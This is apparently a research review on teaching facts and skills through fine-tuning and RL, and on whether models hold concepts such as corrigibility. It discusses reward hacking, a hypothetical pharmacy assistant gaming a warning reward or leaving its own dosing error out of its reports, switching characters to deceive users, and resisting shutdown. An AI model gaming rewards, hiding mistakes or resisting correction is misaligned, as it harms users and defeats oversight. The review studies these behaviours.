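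In general, the documents worked better for claims to which the model had assigned a higher probability before training. The hardest claims in this study were hard because they contradicted something the model had already learned, whereas a gap in its knowledge would have been easier to fill.

The study is less informative about facts missing from pretraining. Some of the false claims it tested concerned events after the model's pretraining data ended, so the model had nothing to unlearn. But these claims denied surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and were already plausible to the original model. Its high scores after training therefore don't show how much it learned. Plausible false claims about earlier events are better evidence, because the documents had to override what the model had learned in pretraining. If documents can replace a fact, they can probably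 also supply a missing one.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, show how an existing association can defeat this kind of training. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this in RL sometimes start behaving badly in unrelated situations, perhaps because pretraining has linked cheating with bad character. A prompt during RL that calls the hacking acceptable can prevent the bad behaviour from spreading.

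Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that described reward hacking as a legitimate way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended it in debate. But after it learned to hack through RL, it behaved worse than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

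In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny used synthetic documents to link reward hacking with specific ethical views not usually connected to it. Models that later learned to hack also took on those views. They conclude that synthetic documents can add an association much more reliably than they can override one. In the failed case, the model had learned the new claim well enough to defend it, so missing material was not the problem. Pretraining seems to have influenced its later behaviour more than the documents did.

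### Side effects and a cheaper method

Training on synthetic documents can also make a model less reliable about what is real, much as the new facts did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Some were real, some came from well-known fiction, and the researchers had made up the rest. Models trained on documents about one false claim became worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones, even though their scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics tests hardly changed.

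Sutradhar and Roger wanted to avoid a separate training run for each claim. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on documents about thousands of false claims, and put the relevant claim in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They wanted the model to treat whatever appeared there as something it already knew.

They then tested the model on claims that had not appeared in training. An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. After training on 100 claims, it succeeded 65% of the time, and after 10,000 claims, 86%. The trained model also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

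This method trains a model to accept supplied facts in general, and it became more reliable as the number of different claims in training grew. It worked less well than training on each claim separately when a user challenged the model's answers. It also worked less well for events after the end of the pretraining data, because the model's answers tended to mention that the information came from the prompt. That is harmless for most uses, and a customer may even prefer a pharmacy assistant that gives the source of a warning.

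### The price of a missing fact

None of these experiments found a fact that a model could not learn from enough suitable text. Researchers needed more text to teach a missing fact, and the text had to present the fact in many ways for the model to use it outside direct questions. But nearly all the new facts consisted of familiar parts. Llama had already learned about cakes, ovens and temperatures, and only had to connect them differently. A model with no concept of temperature would have had much more to learn, and these experiments didn't measure how much.

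The cost can still be large when there are many facts. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate 20 million tokens for one claim, or $4 per million. If each of the pharmacy chain's 50,000 drug interactions needed 1 to 5 million tokens, generating the full 50 to 250 billion tokens would cost $200,000 to $1 million before any training. This estimate is probably far too high, because most of the claims in that study had to replace something the model had already learned, and a new interaction usually doesn't. Allen-Zhu and Li's results also suggest that varied text about some of the medicines would help the model learn about the others.

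The chain may not need to teach the model any interactions if it can look up the relevant one and add it to the prompt when a customer asks. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use facts supplied in the prompt. But the assistant would still have to notice when a customer needed a warning.

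## Can training combine skills that a model holds only separately?

To notice that a customer needs a warning, the pharmacy assistant may have to combine two facts it knows, such as what a branded painkiller contains and what is dangerous to take with blood thinners. In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, models could combine invented facts only by writing out the intermediate step.

Most research on whether training can close this gap concerns reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics, programming and artificial puzzles, where a program can check the answers. Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches models new skills or only makes them use skills they already have more often.

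### Measuring success over many attempts

Much of the disagreement concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@1,000 can produce the right answer but rarely does.

To estimate pass@k, researchers let the model make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

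where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts and gets one right. For k = 8, the fraction is C(63, 8) / C(64, 8) = 56/64, so pass@8 is 0.125. This makes sense, because the one correct attempt has 8 chances in 64 of being among the eight chosen.

Lucky guesses can make the measure meaningless. A model that picks at random between two options has a pass@10 of 99.9%.

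### Base models catch up with enough attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts per problem.

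RL can raise a model's success rate in one attempt (pass@1) while lowering its success rate over many attempts (pass@k). Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and RL raises the success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it on the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained model averages 45% and the base model 1%. With 500 attempts per problem, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each, while the RL-trained model still solves only the first. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

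The base models could solve hard problems by reasoning, not just by guessing. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it ever solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of these 25 problems, at least one solution used correct reasoning. They also found that the base model gave high probabilities to the RL-trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

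By contrast, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on long worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, raised the success rate well above the base model's at both small and large k. Yue and colleagues conclude that SFT of this kind can add new ways of reasoning, while the RL methods they tested could not take a model beyond what its base model could already do.

There is good evidence that these RL runs mostly elicited existing skills. But the base models could already solve most of the test problems occasionally, so RL could improve their results without building new skills. This improvement may still be very useful to a developer, since customers need a correct answer without asking the same question 500 times.

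### Teaching f(g(x)) to a model that knows f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, made the same objection and designed a task that a model could not have seen in pretraining. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They showed Llama-3.1-8B the definitions, collected its correct worked answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each name meant.

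The researchers then trained the model with RL on nested pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), rewarding only the correct final string. They tested it on functions that had not appeared in the RL problems. It solved 64% of the new pairs, about 27% of problems with three nested functions and about 15% of those with four. Before RL, it had solved about 5% of the problems with three functions and 1% of those with four. When the RL used single functions instead, the model solved less than 25% of the pairs and almost none of the longer problems.

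The gap at large k also depended on difficulty. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up as k increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. On problems with five nested functions, the RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly a thousand. When a model already solves the problems occasionally, RL seems to do little more than bring out answers it could already produce. RL seems to do more than that when the model almost never solves them.

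RL on pairs of functions also changed the mistakes the model made on problems with three. Before RL, most of its failures came from ignoring the nesting and working out only one function. Afterwards it never did this, and its most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

Practice at combining string functions also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basic skills of both tasks, then used RL only on the string functions. Its accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17% to 35%. A model given the same RL but no training in Countdown's basic skills failed completely, so the practice helped only when the model already had the skills that the new task required.

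Combining functions may not have been new to Llama. Its pretraining text must have contained a lot of code with nested functions. The first stage of the experiment then trained it on about 116,000 solutions to single-function problems, which may have taught it to stop after one function. If so, RL partly restored an old skill. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with the definitions in the prompt, would help settle this.

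### RL chooses among the strategies it finds

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a model knew before RL. They used arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. In half the problems, the model had to apply a list of steps to a given number. In the other half, it was given the steps and the result and had to find the starting number.

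The researchers taught a small Qwen model two strategies. Forward reasoning takes the steps in order, which suits the first kind of problem but leaves the model with an equation to solve on the second kind. Backward reasoning starts from the end and undoes each step, which suits the second kind. They used SFT to train one copy of the model on only forward solutions, one on only backward solutions, and one on a random mixture. All three solved about 80% of problems with two to five steps. The researchers then used RL on problems with six to nine steps.

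| Strategy in the SFT examples | Applying steps, before and after RL | Undoing steps, before and after RL | All problems after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% | 50.8% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% | 95.7% |

With both strategies available, the model learned when to use each within about 40 training steps and reached at least 95% accuracy in every run. With only one, it stalled near 60% or 50%. On problems that its strategy didn't suit, its accuracy stayed close to the 9% expected from guessing among eleven symbols.

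Three models that looked equally good before RL therefore had very different prospects. The weaker two probably had the material for the other strategy, since Qwen's pretraining text almost certainly included people solving equations by undoing steps. But after SFT on 2,048 examples of a single strategy, RL never brought the other one back.

A further experiment tested whether RL could teach the model to chain problems together, using the answer to one as part of the next. RL greatly improved performance on chains of three to five problems when the SFT data included chains of two, but produced no improvement when the data contained only separate problems, even though the model could solve each part.

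Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The difficulty of the RL problems may explain much of the difference. Yuan and colleagues started RL with pairs, which their model sometimes got right, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more. Lucky guesses may also have interfered. A whole transformed string is almost impossible to guess, but guessing one of eleven symbols earns a reward about 9% of the time, and each such reward reinforces the faulty reasoning that came before it.

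### RL needs at least one success

Qu directly tested how much training depends on early successes, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 40718 into 07184 and then 37184. Each test problem required two to four operations, with at least one of each kind. A program checked every intermediate string, so a correct final answer got no credit if any earlier step was wrong.

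Qu used SFT to make several versions of three small models, then trained each version with the same RL. The table shows the share of single attempts that succeeded before and after RL. The results after RL are averages over three runs.

| SFT before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, never combined | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.476 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, then 100 combined examples | 0.064 → 0.452 | 0.548 → 0.979 | 0.046 → 0.311 |
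| Both operations, then 300 combined examples | 0.751 → 0.988 | 0.960 → 0.989 | 0.192 → 0.868 |
| First operation only, then 300 combined examples | 0.003 → 0.172 | 0.001 → 0.234 | 0.005 → 0.399 |

Although the models in the top row performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, none of them solved any test problems before RL, and two of the three learned nothing from RL.

Gemma was the exception, possibly because it could already solve a few of the RL training prompts. According to its training logs, it solved six of the 2,000 prompts at least once before RL began, with 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of the six exactly once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. A model with that rate would have a nearly two-thirds chance of failing all 9,600 attempts on the 150-problem test given before RL. Gemma's score of zero on that test is therefore compatible with its later improvement.

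A few successes can matter this much because of how RL assigns credit. Qu used GRPO, a common method that makes a group of attempts at each problem and gives each attempt a score

A = (r − mean of r) / standard deviation of r,

where r is the attempt's reward. Training makes attempts with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. A group in which every attempt fails teaches the model nothing. But if one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, it gets a score of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so a rare success has a strong effect.

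The chance of ever getting that first success can be low. Suppose the model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and a training run makes 38,400 attempts, for instance 256 in each of 150 updates. The chance of at least one reward is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^38,400 ≈ 0.32.

About two runs in three would end without any reward. With a success rate of one in a thousand, the same run would produce about 38 rewards on average, even if the model never improved. Both models have the necessary skills, and the second combines them a hundred times more often, but an engineer who saw RL fail on the first and work on the second might think that only the second had those skills.

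The bottom row of the table covers models that had not been taught the second operation. They were trained on the same 300 combined examples, but barely learned to solve the problems from SFT. Qwen3-1.7B reached 0.003, compared with 0.751 for the version that had learned both operations. This is unusually clean evidence that a behaviour is harder to train when one of its parts is missing. The gap was not permanent, though, since even these models improved with RL once they had a few successes.

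These models also still failed almost every test of the second operation on its own, even though they used it correctly in some complete solutions. A tester who checked each skill separately would have wrongly concluded that the models had not learned it.

### Supervised examples and practice on whole tasks

SFT doesn't require the model to find a correct solution by chance. If a model gives a correct solution a probability of 10⁻⁵, RL will probably never come across it, but an SFT example of that solution adds about 11.5 to the loss and pushes the model strongly towards it. Qu's 300 combined examples had this effect on Qwen3-1.7B. However, what the model learns may not generalise far beyond the examples.

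*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and RL on problems about data structures, the ways programs organise information. A typical problem gives a list of numbers and a series of insertions and deletions, and asks for the final list. For SFT, the researchers wrote templates that explain each operation, and a program filled in the numbers. SFT worked well on problems of the size used in training but did much worse on larger ones. RL held up better as the problems grew.

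This comparison doesn't show that SFT can teach only narrow skills, because every SFT solution followed a fixed template and the data may have been too uniform. In RL, the model could vary its explanations and keep whatever worked. SFT also did much worse than RL in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, reaching only 15% on pairs of functions and never more than 2.6% on three. But they used rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own correct answers. A model that rarely combines functions correctly produces few examples to learn from, and the method ignores its wrong answers, whereas RL makes them less likely.

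For both methods, the choice of training problems matters a great deal. He et al. used RL to train one copy of each model on single operations and another on whole sequences. The first copies improved at single operations but improved little or not at all on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. The second copies improved on sequences and were about as good at single operations as the first. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics. After RL, models often scored above 69% on separate skills, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed two of those skills together.

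Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate. A model that gets 1% of single steps wrong could fail up to 20% of problems with 20 steps. He and colleagues also proved a bound that allows for situations the model has rarely practised:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε.

Here ε is the error rate on single-step training problems. A situation's ratio is the average number of times it occurs in a full solution divided by its share of the single-step training problems, and C is the largest such ratio across all situations that can arise. Suppose a situation makes up one in a thousand training problems but arises in one full solution out of five. A model that always gets it wrong, and everything else right, has a single-step error rate of only 0.1%, but C is 0.2/0.001 = 200 and the model fails 20% of the full problems.

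The bound no longer applies if a situation never occurs in single-step training. For instance, merging two earlier results can require choices that no single-step problem contains. He and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model splits a list into parts, works on each part and merges the results. The models were nearly perfect at the separate skills, but as the lists got longer, those that had practised only these skills soon scored almost zero on the full task.

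He and colleagues found that whole-task practice also has a limit. Models trained on sequences improved only modestly on new tasks that required skills outside their training. This resembles the failure on Countdown when models lacked the basic skills, though it was less complete.

### Larger models and less tidy tasks

The models in the experiments on combining skills had between 1 and 8 billion weights, and the largest that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion. A larger model knows more skills and probably combines them by chance more often, so RL would have more successes to reinforce. But it could also be given tasks with many more steps, where complete solutions remain rare. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger.

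In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) first trained a model from scratch on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew what its pretraining had contained. RL taught the model to merge several replacements into one valid step and to reuse these shortcuts. Whether the shortcuts emerged depended on whether pretraining had organised the simple steps into procedures. The researchers then used RL to train Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. In 16 attempts, the trained model could find compressed solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. It is hard to explain this as a small change in how often the model gave answers it already produced, though the skills it combined still came from its earlier training.

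*ProRL* (2025), which Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite, reports that new abilities can also emerge when RL continues for much longer on hard problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond a model's limit, adds teacher guidance on those, and then applies RL. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The teacher supplied some of the reasoning, so the pass@256 gains don't show what RL could have found by itself.

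Everyday requests are also harder to divide into skills than operations on strings are. In the closest test, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to turn users' requests into calls to software tools. Training on requests that needed one call did not carry over well to requests that needed several, but training on the latter worked for both. The pilot was small, with 300 training examples of each kind.

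For the pharmacy assistant, this suggests training on complete conversations in which the customer mentions blood thinners and later asks about the branded painkiller, as well as on separate questions about ingredients and interactions. The chain could use SFT on some of these conversations and then RL on others. But a reward for warning is much easier to earn by accident than a reward for transforming a string correctly. If the chain rewarded warnings only in dangerous cases and never penalised unnecessary ones, an assistant that warned everyone who asked about painkillers would earn the maximum reward without working out what was in the tablets.

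## Could a model lack the concepts that alignment needs?

An assistant that warns everyone who asks about painkillers has learned a substitute for the behaviour the pharmacy chain wanted. The chain could probably fix this by penalising unnecessary warnings, because the model already has a concept of medicines that are dangerous to take together. Some AI safety researchers worry about a harder case, in which an AI has no concept that matches what its developers want.

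Their usual example is corrigibility, which means letting people correct, retrain or switch off an AI without the AI resisting or misleading them. Suppose the chain's pharmacists review the assistant's advice, and the chain fine-tunes it on 5,000 conversations in which it accepts their corrections. The argument that this could fail has four premises:

1. To defer to correction in new situations, a model needs a concept of leaving people able to correct it.
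2. With the usual amounts of data, fine-tuning can point to a concept that the model already has, but it can't build one that takes a very long description in the model's own terms.
3. If the concept is missing or very long, training settles on a substitute that agrees with it on the training examples and differs from it elsewhere.
4. Some concepts that alignment needs are missing from AI systems, or very long in their terms.

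One substitute here is "do what the pharmacist says", which fits all 5,000 conversations. Suppose the assistant's records show that it gave a customer the wrong dose last week and nobody noticed. A corrigible assistant would report the mistake so that the pharmacists could correct it. An assistant with the substitute has no instruction to report the mistake, so it might leave it out of its weekly summary.

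The length of a concept's description matters because a longer description has more alternatives to rule out. There are 2^n descriptions of n bits, and an example that only tests whether a rule gives the right answer can rule out at most half of those remaining. For a concept of ten million bits, 5,000 such examples would leave at least 2^9,995,000 candidates. Full written responses carry more information, though much of it concerns wording. Training would tend to find a rule that fits the examples and is easy to build from what the model already has.

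### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The last premise is the most disputed. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a hypothesis that would make it false for most human concepts. According to the reference page *Natural Abstraction*, the hypothesis starts from the claim that predicting how a physical system affects things far away takes much less information than describing the whole system. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but an engineer can work out how hard it pushes on a piston from little more than its temperature and pressure. Its other part is that these short summaries are the concepts people use, and that many different kinds of system will learn roughly the same ones.

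*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of Wentworth's research, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from his mathematical account of what an abstraction is. That account relies on redundant information, which can be recovered from many separate parts of a system, just as a room's temperature can be estimated from the air in any corner. The reviewers wrote formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results but criticised the project's progress and its relevance to alignment. A theorem about redundant information can't by itself show that a language model's concept of honesty matches ours.

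Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, considers what would follow if the hypothesis were false. He thinks his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, is mainly about whether the hypothesis is true, and he gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about it. He imagines an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It simulates every particle in people's bodies, but its reasoning never uses the concept of a person. To give this AI an instruction about people, someone would have to specify the instruction in terms of quantum fields.

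In such a world, Wentworth expects most technical approaches to alignment to fail. Developers couldn't give a very powerful AI human values or make it follow instructions as people meant them, because the words would have no reliable translation into its terms. Corrigibility would fail too, unless it were a concept so natural that even a very alien AI could express it. He adds that "no translation" is an oversimplification, and that he would actually expect a translation so long that developers would need very high precision to instil it.

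### Which concepts might differ

In a comment under Wentworth's essay, Yudkowsky took a more graded view, with expectations that vary by type of concept. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects more divergence in concepts about actions and what they make possible, and much more in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on facts about whoever uses them.

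"Easy to understand" is one of Yudkowsky's examples. A person calls a proof easy if they can follow it without much effort, but an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead have separate categories for problems that yield to seven different methods, with no general notion of easiness. Yudkowsky counts corrigibility and human values as heavily reflective. In 2022 he described AI thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Another commenter, Martin Randall, pointed out that the later version is much milder.

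*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay hosted by the University of Chicago, instead considers an AI fairly likely to share our concepts of everyday objects, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. But it considers alien concepts very likely in physics and mathematics, where people have repeatedly replaced their own concepts with more useful ones. On this view, a more capable AI might abandon the concept of an electron.

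The essay also describes how an AI could lose a concept. Developers might make an AI corrigible towards human beings, and the AI might later adopt a new picture of the world in which "human being" is no longer a real category. Its deference would then have nothing to apply to. If this can happen, finding the right concept in a model today doesn't guarantee that the model will still have it after much more training.

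Yudkowsky's category may be too broad, because a system can learn a concept that depends on someone else's mind. Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, thought he could learn what an alien species finds easy or ethical without consulting his own reactions. An AI could presumably learn what people find easy in the same way. Corrigibility is harder because the AI has to apply the concept to itself. It has to recognise when its own plan would prevent a correction, not only when a character in a story is corrigible.

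### Predicting people requires a model of what they value

Several commenters replied that an AI trained to predict people would need to represent human values whether or not it shared them. Human values depend on facts about human minds, but so does human behaviour, and treating people as pursuing certain goals is an efficient way to predict what they will do. Lucius Bushnaq extended this argument to values that people profess but don't live up to. Someone predicting the mistakes students will make on a maths problem benefits from knowing the right answer, and someone predicting how people argue about ethics may benefit from knowing what those people are trying to express.

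This reply is strong for language models, because they are pretrained to predict human text. A model with no concept of a broken promise would be bad at predicting novels, court records and letters to advice columns. The reply is weaker for the imaginary quantum AI, which can predict every word a person says by simulating their brain. But real models have nowhere near enough computing power to do that, so short summaries of what people want should be much more useful to them.

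The commenters also disagreed about situations that no human reviewer sees. Suppose an AI has learned to predict whether a reviewer would approve of a plan. A reviewer who is present can confirm or reject the prediction. Without one, the AI has to rely on its own stand-in for the reviewer's judgement, and one commenter argued that an alien stand-in could be badly wrong. Dukakis answered that this amounts to saying that the AI might fail to generalise. If so, better training methods could reduce the problem, even if the AI's concepts remain strange.

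### Having a concept and acting on it

Even if the commenters are right, they have shown only that a model probably has certain concepts and uses them to predict people. A model has a concept of honesty if its activations distinguish honest from dishonest statements across many subjects. It uses that concept for prediction if it relies on it when continuing an honest character's speech. For alignment, the concept also has to govern what the model does as an assistant. A novelist can write both honest and dishonest characters convincingly, and we can't tell from either whether the novelist is honest.

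Yudkowsky also had a separate worry. Even if an AI had a reasonably short translation of what its developers wanted, he doubted that current training methods could reliably aim the AI at it. He guessed that he disagreed with others more about this than about whether an AI's concepts would be alien. Wentworth replied that they probably agreed on this point, because he didn't expect such training to aim an AI reliably either. Both therefore expect fine-tuning to be unreliable even when the model has the relevant concept, so on their view a failure wouldn't show that the concept was missing.

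### A character learned in pretraining

Marks and colleagues are more optimistic about aiming fine-tuning at the right traits. In their persona selection model, post-training elicits and refines one of the characters that a model learned to simulate in pretraining, which they call the Assistant. If that is right, the model already has the concepts for describing a deferential or honest character, and developers only have to make such a character more probable.

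The interpretability evidence partly supports them. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version, which suggests that most features keep their meaning after post-training. Another research group, whose work Marks and colleagues cite, found a direction in activations that tracks how much a model behaves like an assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

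Marks and colleagues also report findings that some features are specific to post-trained models. In one study, these made up less than 1% of features. They often concern refusal, false information and questions about the model's own emotions, so the few features that look new are concentrated in behaviours that matter for alignment. Some may be features from pretraining that post-training strengthened. But the count could also be too low, because current tools may be worse at finding features built in post-training than those from pretraining.

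Results on new capabilities are also mixed. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining. In another, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. The chess result may be a counterexample to the argument's second premise.

The persona selection model also suggests where to look for gaps. Marks and colleagues list several traits that rarely appear in fiction, including comfort with being switched off or modified, uncertainty about one's own nature, and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. Comfort with being switched off is very close to corrigibility. Pretraining text contains many obedient employees and many fictional computers that fight to stay on, but few characters who calmly accept being rewritten. Marks and colleagues therefore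 recommend adding examples of such characters to the pretraining data. The concepts of switching off, consent and calm are each common, so perhaps only their combination is missing.

### Does anything act besides the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does. At one extreme, the model could be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it could be like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and can take it off. In that case, we could not rely much on the Assistant having a good concept of correction, because something else would decide how the system behaved.

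They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers then train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever someone asks about the Olympics. Switching would deceive the user even though neither character lied. Checking whether the character understands honesty, or even whether it is committed to honesty, would not detect this deception.

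In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message in which the user flips a coin to choose between a harmless maths task and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model gave "heads", which led to the maths task, a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model usually gave each outcome about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had evidently affected text written in the user's voice. This could mean that the model itself has acquired goals, or only that post-training made the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes.

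In a shorter summary of the same work, Marks and colleagues add that longer and more intensive post-training might make future systems less like any character from pretraining. Reinforcement learning can produce expert chess and Go players from random weights with no human examples, so it doesn't need a human character to start from.

### Can flawed labels point to the right concept?

An early experiment at OpenAI tested whether fine-tuning can point to a concept that the trainer understands less well than the model does. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small model label examples and then fine-tuned a much larger one on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

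recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

The larger models consistently did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 came close to GPT-3.5's level when the researchers also encouraged it to keep confident answers that disagreed with the labels. The large model seems to have partly settled on the intended task, which pretraining had already made easy to represent. If it had only learned its supervisor's rule, it would have copied the supervisor's mistakes.

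The results were much worse on the task closest to alignment, predicting which of two chat responses people would prefer. With ordinary fine-tuning, the student recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task. Burns and colleagues also warned that people had probably written about all their tasks in the pretraining text, at least indirectly. A concept that no person has ever expressed could be harder to elicit. And a model that is very good at predicting people might learn "what the supervisor would label as right" at least as easily as "what is right". The two concepts would differ only where the supervisor makes mistakes.

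### Moral concepts in base models

More recent studies have looked for moral concepts directly. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used a theory from psychology that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they took a model's average activations on short scenarios about it and subtracted the average on contrasting scenarios:

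v = mean(h on target scenarios) − mean(h on contrasting scenarios).

They then measured how far the activations for Reddit posts pointed along v, using posts that people had labelled with the same concerns. In all 35 combinations of seven base models and five concerns, v separated the relevant posts from the rest better than chance. The models had therefore learned something about each concern before any post-training.

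The weakest of these separations may be very slight, since the researchers' general lower bound is an AUC of 0.55. At that bound, a randomly chosen relevant post scores higher than an irrelevant one 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The base models represented authority most strongly of the five concerns. Authority is also the concern closest to corrigibility, but an employee can respect a manager's authority and still hide mistakes from them.

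Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect answers, by adding a multiple of v to a model's activations while it filled in a questionnaire on moral views. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. With post-training, this effect rose more than threefold in Llama-3.1-8B and about twentyfold in Mistral-7B, but fell to between a quarter and a half of its earlier level in the Qwen models. A concept already present in a base model can therefore have much more or much less influence after post-training. However, the questionnaire measures only stated views, and a model could endorse fairness on every item and still treat users unfairly.

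In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained separate probes for six moral concerns (the same five and liberty) on three small base models to see how these concepts relate to one another. The six probe directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The directions would have been nearly the same if the models represented only whether a text was about morality, so the models distinguished the concerns. Because the similarity was higher than for the non-moral concepts, the models also represented something the concerns had in common, which might be morality or just emotional intensity.

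The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this grouping, and the most consistent pair, care and sanctity, had one concern from each group. But his test couldn't have shown clearly whether this is a sign of alien concepts. There are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in ten.

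### Can models represent their own states?

The evidence on morality concerns human concepts that models can learn from text about people, but reflective concepts may also require a model to represent facts about itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by adding a concept's activations to a Claude model as it ran and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In one example, the concept was text in capital letters, and the model reported something related to shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

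With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may invent other details of their reports. In a second test, he inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model normally called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the visible text.

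*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces where this ability comes from in open models. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to notice an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The researchers also compared training methods on Olmo 3.1 32B. The table shows the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, in percentage points, so a model that answers at random scores zero. The "preference pairs" are 5,000 pairs of better and worse responses, which the researchers used to train a LoRA in one pass with DPO.

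| Training | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Released SFT model | −11.5 |
| Released SFT model, then SFT on the better responses | −13.5 |
| Released SFT model, then DPO on the preference pairs | +14.4 |
| Same, with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Base model, then DPO on the preference pairs | +8.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the better responses failed, but training that contrasted them with worse responses succeeded. The pairs didn't need to come from any particular subject area.

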